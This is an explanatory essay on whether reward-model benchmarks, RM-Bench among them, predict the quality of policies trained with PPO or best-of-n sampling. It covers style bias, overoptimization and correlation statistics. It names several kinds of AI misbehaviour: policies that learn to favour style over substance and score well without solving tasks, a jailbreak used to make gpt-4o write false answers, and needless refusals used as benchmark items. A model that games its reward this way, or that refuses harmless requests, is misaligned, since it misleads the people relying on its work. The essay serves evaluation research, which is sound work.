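# Does style-controlled reward model accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

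## Reward models, their benchmarks and the policies trained on them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which estimates how much a person would prefer that answer or how correct it is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot that follows instructions. Collecting human judgements takes time and money, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of them and use it to score the far larger number of answers generated during training. The policy is the language model that generates these answers.

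Reward model benchmarks are meant to help developers predict, before training, which reward model will yield the best policy. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, argued that existing benchmarks do this poorly, partly because a reward model can score well on them by recognising a style. Their benchmark pairs correct answers with wrong ones that may be longer or better formatted, and they report that accuracy on it correlates more strongly with the quality of the trained policy than accuracy on the standard benchmark, RewardBench, does. They use "style" to mean only length and Markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type).

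### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model. Developers swap the part that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs a single number, then train the result on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair a person, or another language model acting as judge, has marked one answer as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is

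$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring down the average over all pairs. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a judge picks one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores: a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, a gap of 2 an 88% chance. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance.

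The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 4.5 means nothing on its own. It also has no term for truth or helpfulness, so a model can lower its loss by rewarding any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the training pairs. If the judges tended to prefer longer answers, the model will reward length. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a publicly available reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

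### Two uses for the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights never change, but each delivered answer takes n answers' worth of computing. Comparing reward models this way takes little computing, since they can all score the same answers. In *RewardBench 2*, a successor to the standard benchmark, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had one fixed policy write 16 answers to each test question and then had 113 reward models choose among them. They deliberately picked a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice hardly mattered.

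The other use is to train the policy. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. In its usual form for language models, the quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is

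$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the current policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the policy assigns to answers have moved since the start, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Malik and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their main runs. With that setting, an answer that training has made ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 0.12 reward points (0.05 times the natural logarithm of 10), so the change is worthwhile only if the answer scores higher than the alternatives by more than that.

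The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates answer quality. Its scores are most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can produce bad answers that score well. Researchers call this overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling is less prone to it because it only chooses among answers the starting policy generates. This is one reason why a good predictor of best-of-n results may not predict the quality of a trained policy as well.

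### Why benchmarks exist, and what RewardBench contains

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that in principle only the finished policy matters, but that training and testing a new language model for every candidate reward model is "prohibitively expensive". They could afford to test only nine reward models. They trained one policy with each and collected 12,190 votes from members of the public over six days to compare the policies.

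A reward model benchmark is a fixed list of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing gives 50% on average. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark with five sections and reports that running one reward model through it takes about 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU.

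| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer against rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong chatbot's answer against a much weaker one's; the rest are answers with high and low ratings |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly trick pairs, such as a good answer against a fluent answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal against a harmful reply, or a helpful reply against a needless refusal |
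| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against buggy code; reference maths solutions against a model's wrong ones |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Pairs from older collections of preferences, counted at half weight |

Liu and colleagues object to the method in the first row, which pairs a strong model with a weak one. This saves money because nobody has to look for errors, but the two answers then differ in many ways. A reward model that has only learned to recognize GPT-4's prose will get such a pair right. In one subset of RewardBench's Chat section, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Twelve of the twenty best open models in the RewardBench paper score above 95% on Chat, so the section does little to distinguish good reward models from one another, whether they respond to style or content.

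The objection is too broad for RewardBench as a whole, though. The Chat section holds 358 of the 2,985 pairs outside the older collections but makes up about 22% of the final score, because all sections have equal weight except one, which counts half. Most of the other pairs work differently. Many of the code pairs differ by one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the trick pairs in Chat Hard often match in style by design. The same twenty models score between 47% and 77% on Chat Hard. Lambert and colleagues knew of earlier work showing that reward models favour longer answers, and they report choosing pairs in which the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter.

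The complaint may still be partly right. Answers matched for length can differ in formatting and tone, and in the maths pairs the right answer always comes from one kind of author and the wrong one from another. Lambert and colleagues concede that formats in the reasoning section may carry cues of this sort. Such a cue raises a reward model's score only if the model already prefers the chosen answer's style, and lowers it if the model prefers the rejected answer's style. The RewardBench score alone therefore does not show whether style has raised or lowered it.

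On whether the scores forecast anything, Lambert and colleagues made no claim. They listed the link between benchmark results and downstream training as an unresolved question and called measuring it a crucial next step. ("Downstream" is the field's word for what happens after the reward model has done its work: how well the policy performs on separate tests.)

### How to test a forecast

The studies that have taken that step use the same method. Researchers record the accuracy of several reward models on the benchmark, then train the same starting policy with each one, keeping the prompts and settings fixed so that only the reward model varies. They test the resulting policies and check whether the results correlate with benchmark accuracy.

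"Policy quality" is a different quantity in each study because the training and testing differ. Frick and colleagues used each reward model to pick pairs from 16 candidate answers per prompt, then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns directly from such pairs. They evaluated the resulting policies by human votes. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, in addition to the 113 in their best-of-n experiment, and tested on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with four reward models.

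A small example shows the arithmetic. All the figures in it are invented, including the reward models.

| Invented reward model | Standard accuracy (%) | Style-controlled accuracy (%) | Policy's test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| B | 65 | 50 | 54 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 51 |
| D | 75 | 45 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 55 | 55 |

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling straight line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. At 0, the best-fitting straight line is flat. For standard accuracy, we multiply each reward model's difference from the average accuracy (70) by its policy's difference from the average score (53), then add the five products to get 55. Dividing this by about 74.2, the largest value the sum could take given how spread out the two lists are, gives r = 0.74. The same steps give r = 0.88 for style-controlled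 accuracy.

Neither figure depends on the size of the effect. A 20-point rise in standard accuracy, from the worst in the table to the best, is associated with a gain of only about 4.4 points in the policy's score, and r would be the same if that gain were ten times larger.

On these numbers, the style-controlled benchmark looks like the better predictor, but with only five reward models, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. If accuracy had nothing to do with policy quality, every assignment of the five policy scores to the five reward models would be equally likely. There are 60 distinct assignments, because two of the scores are equal, and 14 of them produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.74, positive or negative. The p-value is therefore 14/60, or 0.23. The textbook formula, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed, gives 0.15. Neither value is below 0.05,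 the customary threshold for statistical significance. A p-value of 0.15 means that chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 15% of the time, not that the benchmark has an 85% chance of working.

A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of true correlations that fit the data reasonably well. The true correlation is the one we would find with an unlimited supply of similar reward models. The method for computing a 95% interval captures the true value in 95 studies out of 100. In the example, the usual method gives an interval from −0.41 to 0.98 for standard accuracy and from −0.03 to 0.99 for style-controlled accuracy. Both intervals include correlations near 0 and near 1, and they overlap almost entirely, so the higher correlation for style-controlled accuracy (0.88 against 0.74) is no evidence that it predicts policy quality better.

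The width of these intervals depends on the number of reward models. Adding test pairs makes each accuracy figure more precise, but each reward model still contributes only one point to the correlation. The policy ratings are noisy too. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the policy trained with the best of the nine reward models earned a rating of 1216 from human voters, with a 95% interval of 1206 to 1226. Three others were rated 1173, 1173 and 1172, each with an interval about 18 points wide. These ratings distinguish the first policy from the other three but are too imprecise to rank those three. This noise tends to pull a measured correlation towards zero, so r can be weak even when the benchmark is good.

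### What a style-controlled benchmark has to add

Nobody in this debate disputes that reward models can favour style over substance, but it is an open question whether measuring this weakness improves predictions of the trained policy's quality. If every reward model gave long answers the same undeserved bonus, and a style-controlled test therefore took 25 points off each model's accuracy, the correlation with policy quality would not change, because a constant shift does not affect r. For the test to help, reward models must differ in how much style sways them, and those differences must affect the policy. The test must also add information beyond ordinary accuracy, which it may not do if reward models that judge substance well score higher on both ordinary and style-controlled pairs.

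For a given set of reward models and a fixed starting policy, does accuracy on style-controlled pairs correlate more strongly with downstream performance than accuracy on ordinary pairs does, and by more than chance would produce? This question needs separate answers for best-of-n sampling and PPO.

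## The claim that accuracy on style-controlled pairs predicts policy quality

Liu and colleagues want a reward model benchmark to identify models that miss small errors, identify models that are biased by style, and produce scores that correlate with the quality of the trained policy. They designed RM-Bench's answer pairs for the first two aims, then ran correlation experiments to check the third.

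### Building the pairs

The main difference from RewardBench is that one strong model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, writes both the chosen and the rejected answer in most of the benchmark. The two answers therefore share the same writing habits, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognizing which model wrote it.

For the chat domain, Liu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval, an established set of open-ended prompts for testing chatbots. They removed 286 prompts that don't call for factual knowledge and had gpt-4o answer the other 519. Then they had gpt-4o spoil its own answers. Chatbots tend to resist writing falsehoods, so the instruction contains 23 worked examples of true sentences turned false, a trick called many-shot jailbreaking. One example gives the knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two by inventing a "middle cruciate ligament". Human annotators checked that each original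 answer was correct and that each error had made it in, and 183 prompts passed both checks. (The paper also gives the figure as 129, but the reported accuracies only work with 183. A hard accuracy of 12.57%, for instance, is 69 correct out of 549 comparisons, three per prompt, and no whole number out of 387 gives the same percentage.)

For maths and code, Liu and colleagues used gpt-4o's own errors instead of planting them. They sampled several answers to each prompt, checked them automatically, and kept one right answer and one wrong one. One code prompt asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The rejected answer calls Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it returns 14.

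The safety domain has two halves. In one, the prompts sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the rejected answer is a needless refusal that gpt-4o wrote under an over-cautious instruction. In the other, the prompts are harmful and gpt-4o's refusal is the chosen answer. Because gpt-4o won't readily write the rejected, harmful replies, they come from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model.

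| Domain | Items | Source of prompts | Origin of the rejected answer | Average tokens in the chosen answer (concise / detailed / Markdown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | AlpacaEval | Error planted by gpt-4o | 40 / 351 / 423 |
| Maths | 529 | MATH, a set of competition problems | gpt-4o's own mistake | 319 / 500 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | HumanEvalPack, a set of programming tasks | gpt-4o's own mistake | 503 / 628 / 664 |
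| Safety: should respond | 157 | XSTest, a test of needless refusals | Refusal by an over-cautious gpt-4o | 25 / 172 / 385 (both halves) |
| Safety: should refuse | 284 | XSTest and two other sets | Harmful reply by the uncensored Llama | as above |

The chosen and rejected answers in the last row have different authors, a weakness that Liu and colleagues criticize in RewardBench. This row counts for an eighth of the overall score, because the four domains have equal weight and the row is half of the safety score.

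The last step is to vary the style. By default gpt-4o writes long answers with headings and bullet points, so Liu and colleagues treated the answers they had collected as the detailed Markdown version. They then had gpt-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarize that to make a concise one. Every prompt ends up with three chosen and three rejected answers. In chat, a Markdown answer is about ten times as long as a concise one, while in code it is about a third longer. The paper describes checking correctness only before this rewriting, so a summary that dropped the planted error could have gone unnoticed.

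### Easy, normal and hard accuracy

Three chosen answers against three rejected answers make nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues arrange them in a grid:

| Chosen answer | Against concise rejected | Against detailed rejected | Against Markdown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy averages the diagonal, where the styles match. Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen answer has the richer style. Hard accuracy averages the three cells above it, where the rejected answer has the richer style.

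In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model scored the true sentence 0.01 above its false counterpart, which counts as a pass, but 0.18 below the false sentence with the extra clause, which counts as a failure.

A reward model that always favoured longer, more heavily formatted responses and ignored substance would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. One that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average (70.1%), scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, so it clearly responds to both substance and style.

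Liu and colleagues cite the 46.6% in their abstract as evidence that even the best reward models do worse than guessing when style favours the worse response. The figure combines Skywork's hard accuracy of 93% in safety with 34% in chat, 28% in maths and 31% in code. The model can evidently tell a refusal from bomb-making instructions whatever the formatting, but finding a wrong step in a long derivation is harder, and there style seems to determine its choice. Ten of the 36 models in the full results exceed 50%, and two reach nearly 70%, so 46.6% is not the best hard accuracy on the benchmark. However, a preference for short answers would also raise hard accuracy.

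Some developers have tried to deal with style by having the reward model output several scores. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, scores correctness and verbosity separately. If the separation worked, right and wrong answers would get clearly different correctness scores at any length. Liu and colleagues found this only in safety, while in maths and code the correctness scores largely overlapped.

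### From a biased reward to a worse policy

The argument that accuracy on such pairs predicts policy quality starts from the concern that reinforcement learning can pass a reward model's biases on to the policy. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that PPO and DPO can teach a policy to favour style over substance, so that it does well on benchmarks without solving the task. They conclude from the maths and code results that current reward models "may lead the policy model astray" in those domains.

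The PPO objective shows how a small bias can turn into a large change in behaviour. If training maximized the objective exactly, the probability of each answer would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a lead of 0.18 reward points multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{0.18/\beta}$. With the β of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used, that is a factor of about 37 in favour of the long false sentence about the cat over the short true one. The 0.01 by which the true sentence beats its false twin multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Real training runs stop well short of the exact optimum, and reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so these factors are only illustrative. But the policy would learn to add clauses much faster than it would learn physics.

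This makes it plausible that a reward model that favours style produces a policy with the same bias. The claim that the policy will also be worse at maths or code needs further support, because a policy can become both wordier and more accurate if its reward model also scores right answers above wrong ones of the same length. Hard accuracy would predict quality if learning style interfered with learning substance, or if the reward models that resist style were also the best at spotting errors. The first experiment tests only whether the policy picks up the style bias, and the others measure how well it performs.

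### Four reward models and the style of their policies

For the experiments on trained policies, Liu and colleagues took four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series of open models, along with the policies trained with them. Each reward model had learned from 60,000 pairs out of a different preference collection: HH-RLHF (human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers), StackExchange (a family of question-and-answer sites), Nectar (rankings by GPT-4) and Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by members of the public). The starting policy was always tulu-2-13b, and the PPO settings and training data were the same, which leaves the reward model as the only intended difference. These are the accuracies (%) that matter for the experiments:

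| Reward model's training data | Chat, hard | Maths, hard | Safety, hard | Code, normal | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.8 | 36.0 | 66.1 | 50.7 | 43.9 |
| StackExchange | 20.2 | 15.9 | 36.8 | 53.7 | 21.8 |
| Nectar | 15.8 | 63.6 | 46.8 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 |

The reward models differ in how much style sways them, as a style-controlled test first requires. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes comes close to the purely style-driven model described above. Its accuracy across all domains is 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal pairs and 15.5% on hard pairs.

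To find out whether the policies inherit the bias, Liu and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model judges a policy's answers to difficult user prompts against those of a baseline. The benchmark comes in an ordinary version and a style-controlled one, which adjusts the result for length and Markdown. They define a policy's style-control score as its relative drop between the two. On their plot the scores are negative, so the definition amounts to

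$$\text{style-control score} = \frac{S_{\text{controlled}} - S_{\text{ordinary}}}{S_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where S is the policy's result. A score of 0 means that the adjustment costs the policy nothing, and a score of −0.10 means that a tenth of its result disappears. The scale on the plot runs from −0.12 to 0. Liu and colleagues report that the score improves as the reward model's hard accuracy in chat goes up, and they call the improvement significant, though they give neither a correlation coefficient nor a test. Three of the four reward models have chat accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2%, so most of the horizontal spread comes from the HH-RLHF model alone.

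This fits the view that the policy picks up the reward model's preference for style, but it isn't evidence about the policy's quality. Suppose one policy wins 40% of its comparisons in the ordinary version and 36% after the adjustment, while another wins 10% in both. The second has the better style-control score (0 against −0.10), even though the first wins far more often in both versions.

The same limitation applies to a companion experiment on AlpacaEval, which has an ordinary version and one that adjusts for length. Liu and colleagues score the policy by the relative change in its win rate against a version of GPT-4 when the length adjustment is applied. Because the adjustment concerns only length, they replaced hard accuracy with accuracy on the one cell of the grid where the chosen answer is concise and the rejected answer is detailed plain text. They again report that the policy's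 score rises with the reward model's accuracy. RM-Bench takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, so the reward model's test and the policy's test share some prompts.

### Maths, code and safety

The experiment most relevant to policy quality compares RM-Bench accuracy with the policies' results on six tests: GSM8K (school word problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) for maths, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for code, and ToxiGen (toxic language) and XSTest for safety. Liu and colleagues expressed each policy's result relative to the starting policy, and the plotted scale runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 15%.

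They chose hard accuracy for maths and safety, reasoning that correctness is crucial there and that answers vary in style, so a reward model has to tell substance from style. They chose normal accuracy for code because language models write code answers in a fairly uniform style, mostly in Markdown, like much of the GitHub and Stack Overflow material they learn from. If all the answers a reward model scores during policy training look alike, its sensitivity to style has little effect.

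The Pearson correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy results was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench accuracy. A linear fit would therefore explain about 30% of the variation in policy results using RM-Bench accuracy and 4% using RewardBench accuracy. Both p-values match the standard formula for twelve data points, which is the number four reward models in three domains would give if the two tests in each domain were averaged. With only four reward models, the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance.

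The rationale for using normal accuracy on code is reasonable, but it means that a third of the points don't measure resistance to style. The four code accuracies also lie between 49.1% and 53.7%, within the range that random guessing on 684 comparisons would usually produce. Liu and colleagues standardized the accuracies by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They don't specify whether they did this within each domain, but the marks on the plotted axis, from −1.0 to 1.5, fit that reading better than the alternative. If so, the 4.5-point gap between the best and worst reward models on code is stretched to nearly the same width as the 50-point gap on maths.

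Using hard accuracy for code would have changed the reward models' positions on the horizontal axis. Nectar's reward model has the lowest normal accuracy on code but the highest hard accuracy, while StackExchange's has the highest normal accuracy and the second-lowest hard accuracy. Across the four models, the two measures correlate at about −0.6. Without the policies' individual results, we can't tell whether the 0.55 would have risen or fallen, and Liu and colleagues don't report a version that uses hard accuracy in all three domains.

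RM-Bench also gives no figure for easy accuracy and only some of the figures for normal accuracy, so the case for style control is incomplete even if the 0.55 is taken at face value. RM-Bench has subtler errors than RewardBench, usually takes both answers from the same author, and sets style against substance. Any of these differences might explain a higher correlation. Correlating the policies' results separately with easy, normal and hard accuracy would have isolated the effect of style, since all three use the same prompts and errors.

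Some of the tests overlap here too. XSTest supplies prompts for RM-Bench's safety domain and is also one of the two safety tests for the policies. HumanEvalPack and HumanEval+ both extend the same set of programming problems. The overlap probably helps any benchmark built from those sources predict the policies' results, but it doesn't obviously favour RM-Bench over RewardBench, which also draws on XSTest and HumanEvalPack.

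This experiment does not include chat. The only chat policy results that Liu and colleagues report are the two changes under style control, so their experiments do not establish whether a reward model with high hard accuracy in chat produces a better conversational policy.

### Best-of-n sampling

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's performance on RM-Bench predicts how well it works for best-of-n sampling. They had tulu-2-13b write several answers to each problem in HumanEval (programming) and MATH, and let each reward model pick one. They then measured the relative gain in accuracy over greedy decoding, in which the policy writes a single answer by always taking the most probable next token. They report that in both domains, reward models that did better on RM-Bench brought larger gains, and they conclude that the benchmark is a reliable guide to choosing a reward model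 for best-of-n sampling.

The reported result lacks a correlation coefficient, a value for n and a comparison with RewardBench. It is also unclear whether "performance on RM-Bench" means hard, normal or average accuracy. The experiment is the least surprising of the set because MATH and HumanEval are the sources of RM-Bench's own maths and code prompts, directly or through HumanEvalPack, and the task is almost the same as the benchmark's, which is to pick a right answer over wrong ones written by the same model. When one policy writes all the candidates, they tend to be similar in style, so style is less of an obstacle and normal accuracy would be the natural predictor. The result therefore supports RM-Bench as a test of spotting errors more than it supports hard accuracy in particular.

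### "Strongly correlates" and "moderate"

The abstract states that RM-Bench "strongly correlates with policy model performance" and calls the benchmark a reliable reference for choosing reward models. The conclusion also calls the correlation strong, but the body of the paper describes the only coefficient it reports for RM-Bench, 0.55, as "a moderate positive correlation trending toward significance". The body's description is the accurate one, since the p-value of 0.07 misses the customary threshold of 0.05. The same passage ends with the more modest claim that RM-Bench "takes a step forward" towards a better-correlated benchmark.

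The stronger wording, "strongly correlates", has spread more widely and remains in the published abstract. Liu and colleagues presented the work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, as an oral, which few accepted papers are given. The coefficients above come from the October 2024 preprint, which Liu and colleagues had not revised by January 2026.

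### The limits that Liu and colleagues acknowledge

Liu and colleagues are more cautious in an appendix than in the abstract. They note that reward models have biases besides the two that RM-Bench covers. They found that one of the Tulu 2.5 reward models strongly prefers code with no explanation around it, and they suspect that some reward models also favour stock phrases such as "think step by step". A reward model with a bias like these could score well on RM-Bench and still reward a policy for the wrong behaviour.

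They also consider whether a benchmark written largely by gpt-4o favours reward models that share gpt-4o's preferences. They reply that none of the reward models they tested is built on gpt-4o, and they plan to add answers from other language models. But a reward model can still learn those preferences from its training pairs, for example when a GPT-4 model ranked the answers. The benchmark's design is a better defence, because gpt-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a preference for its prose favours neither. The exception is the harmful prompts, where the uncensored Llama wrote the rejected answers.

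Finally, Liu and colleagues warn that the correlation may not hold when the starting model, training algorithm or hyperparameters (settings such as β that the developers fix in advance) change, since all the trained policies in their experiments share these. They cite Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose developers, they write, mixed PPO and DPO in its later training. They add that the reward model is crucial but is only one of the things that determine the result.

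## The finding that accuracy predicts best-of-n results but not reinforcement learning results

Liu and colleagues checked their claim about PPO with only four reward models. Eight months later, Malik and colleagues introduced a new benchmark, RewardBench 2, and compared its scores with PPO results for 17 reward models and best-of-n results for 113. The scores predicted best-of-n results well. For PPO, they separated broken reward models from working ones but could not rank the working ones, and the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies. Malik and colleagues also ran RM-Bench on the same 17 reward models, so their data directly test Liu and colleagues' claim about RM-Bench.

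### How RewardBench 2 differs from RM-Bench

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts against twenty widely used tests of trained policies to rule out overlap, whereas RM-Bench's prompts overlap with such tests.

In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing therefore gives 25% accuracy, rather than the 50% it would give with two answers.

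| Domain | Prompts | Right answer against wrong answers | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate answer against answers with factual errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" against answers that break it | A program, plus manual checks |
| Maths | 183 | Correct solution against incorrect ones | Majority vote among sampled solutions, plus manual checks |
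| Safety | 450 | Full or partial refusal against replies that comply | Written criteria, plus manual checks |
| Focus | 495 | On-topic answer against answers to a slightly different question | The way the answers were produced |
| Ties | 102 | Several right answers against several wrong ones | Manual checks |

The ties domain contains prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well there if every right colour outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right ones.

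Malik and colleagues did not control length or Markdown, so RewardBench 2 is not style-controlled. However, they drew the answers from 20 different language models, so that no single model's habits would identify the right answer. While building the factuality domain, they found that reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made on their own than with errors the models were told to insert. RM-Bench's chat domain uses inserted errors.

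Zhilin Wang, who trains reward models, criticized the benchmark in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025). He objected that language models alone decide which answers are right in the factuality, focus and safety domains, and pointed to an item whose "right" answer omits a word the prompt required while the wrong answers include it. The objection is too strong for safety, where Malik and colleagues report checking every item by hand. Wang also doubted that reward models trained on pairs should be expected to meet the ties criterion, and found it hard to believe that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 23rd. In a later version of the benchmark paper, Pro is ahead by 79.5 to 77.7. Wang recommended RM-Bench as a general benchmark.

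Mislabelled items should mostly add noise, which weakens correlations with any downstream result. They could help explain why accuracy fails to predict PPO results, but not why it predicts best-of-n results. Accuracy on RM-Bench, whose labels Wang rates highly, also fails to predict PPO results.

### Best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models

The policy in the best-of-n experiment was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers to follow instructions, without reinforcement learning. It generated 16 answers per prompt on seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for maths, HumanEval+ for code, BIG-Bench Hard for reasoning, IFEval for following precise instructions, PopQA for factual questions and AlpacaEval 2 for open-ended chat.

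Across the 113 reward models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average best-of-n result on the seven tests (the usual 95% interval is 0.82 to 0.91). Maths accuracy predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well, while factuality accuracy had the highest correlation overall. Accuracy on the focus and ties domains predicted results less well, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of any downstream test for those skills.

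The choice of a weak policy limits how far this result generalizes. With the stronger policies that Malik and colleagues rejected, including the finished Tulu 3 8B and the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the reward models' results on one downstream test no longer correlated with their results on another. When most answers are already right, a reward model has little room to improve on random picking. If 8 of 16 answers are right, picking at random succeeds half the time and a perfect reward model gains 50 percentage points. If 15 are right, random picking succeeds 94% of the time and a perfect reward model gains 6. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies where the choice of answer makes a large difference. When a strong policy answers easy questions, there is little difference in results for a benchmark to predict.

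### PPO with 17 reward models

For the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model and trained it once with each of 17 of their own reward models. Each run took two days on 16 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), whereas scoring an average 8B reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes. They used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

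The reward models differ in their starting model and training pairs. Some were trained on the Tulu collection (270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged), some on the Skywork collection (80,000 pairs selected from older sets), and some on both. Malik and colleagues made three of the models bad on purpose by flipping preference labels so that worse answers counted as better. The table gives the published scores for all 17. The best-of-n column is the average over the seven tests above, and the PPO column is the trained policy's average over nine tests. The starting policy averages 54.1 on those nine tests.

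| No. | Starting model | Training pairs | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 69.1 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 68.4 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 67.2 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 66.9 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 67.3 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
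| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 67.5 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 66.3 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 41.4 | 56.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 22.1 | 50.7 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
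| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 70.1 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 71.2 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 70.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 67.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

For the lowest-scoring reward models, RewardBench 2 accuracy is a rough but sensible guide to policy quality. Reward model 12 scores far below chance, so it has learned to prefer wrong answers, and its policy lost 16 points. Reward model 11 scores close to chance, and its policy ended where it started.

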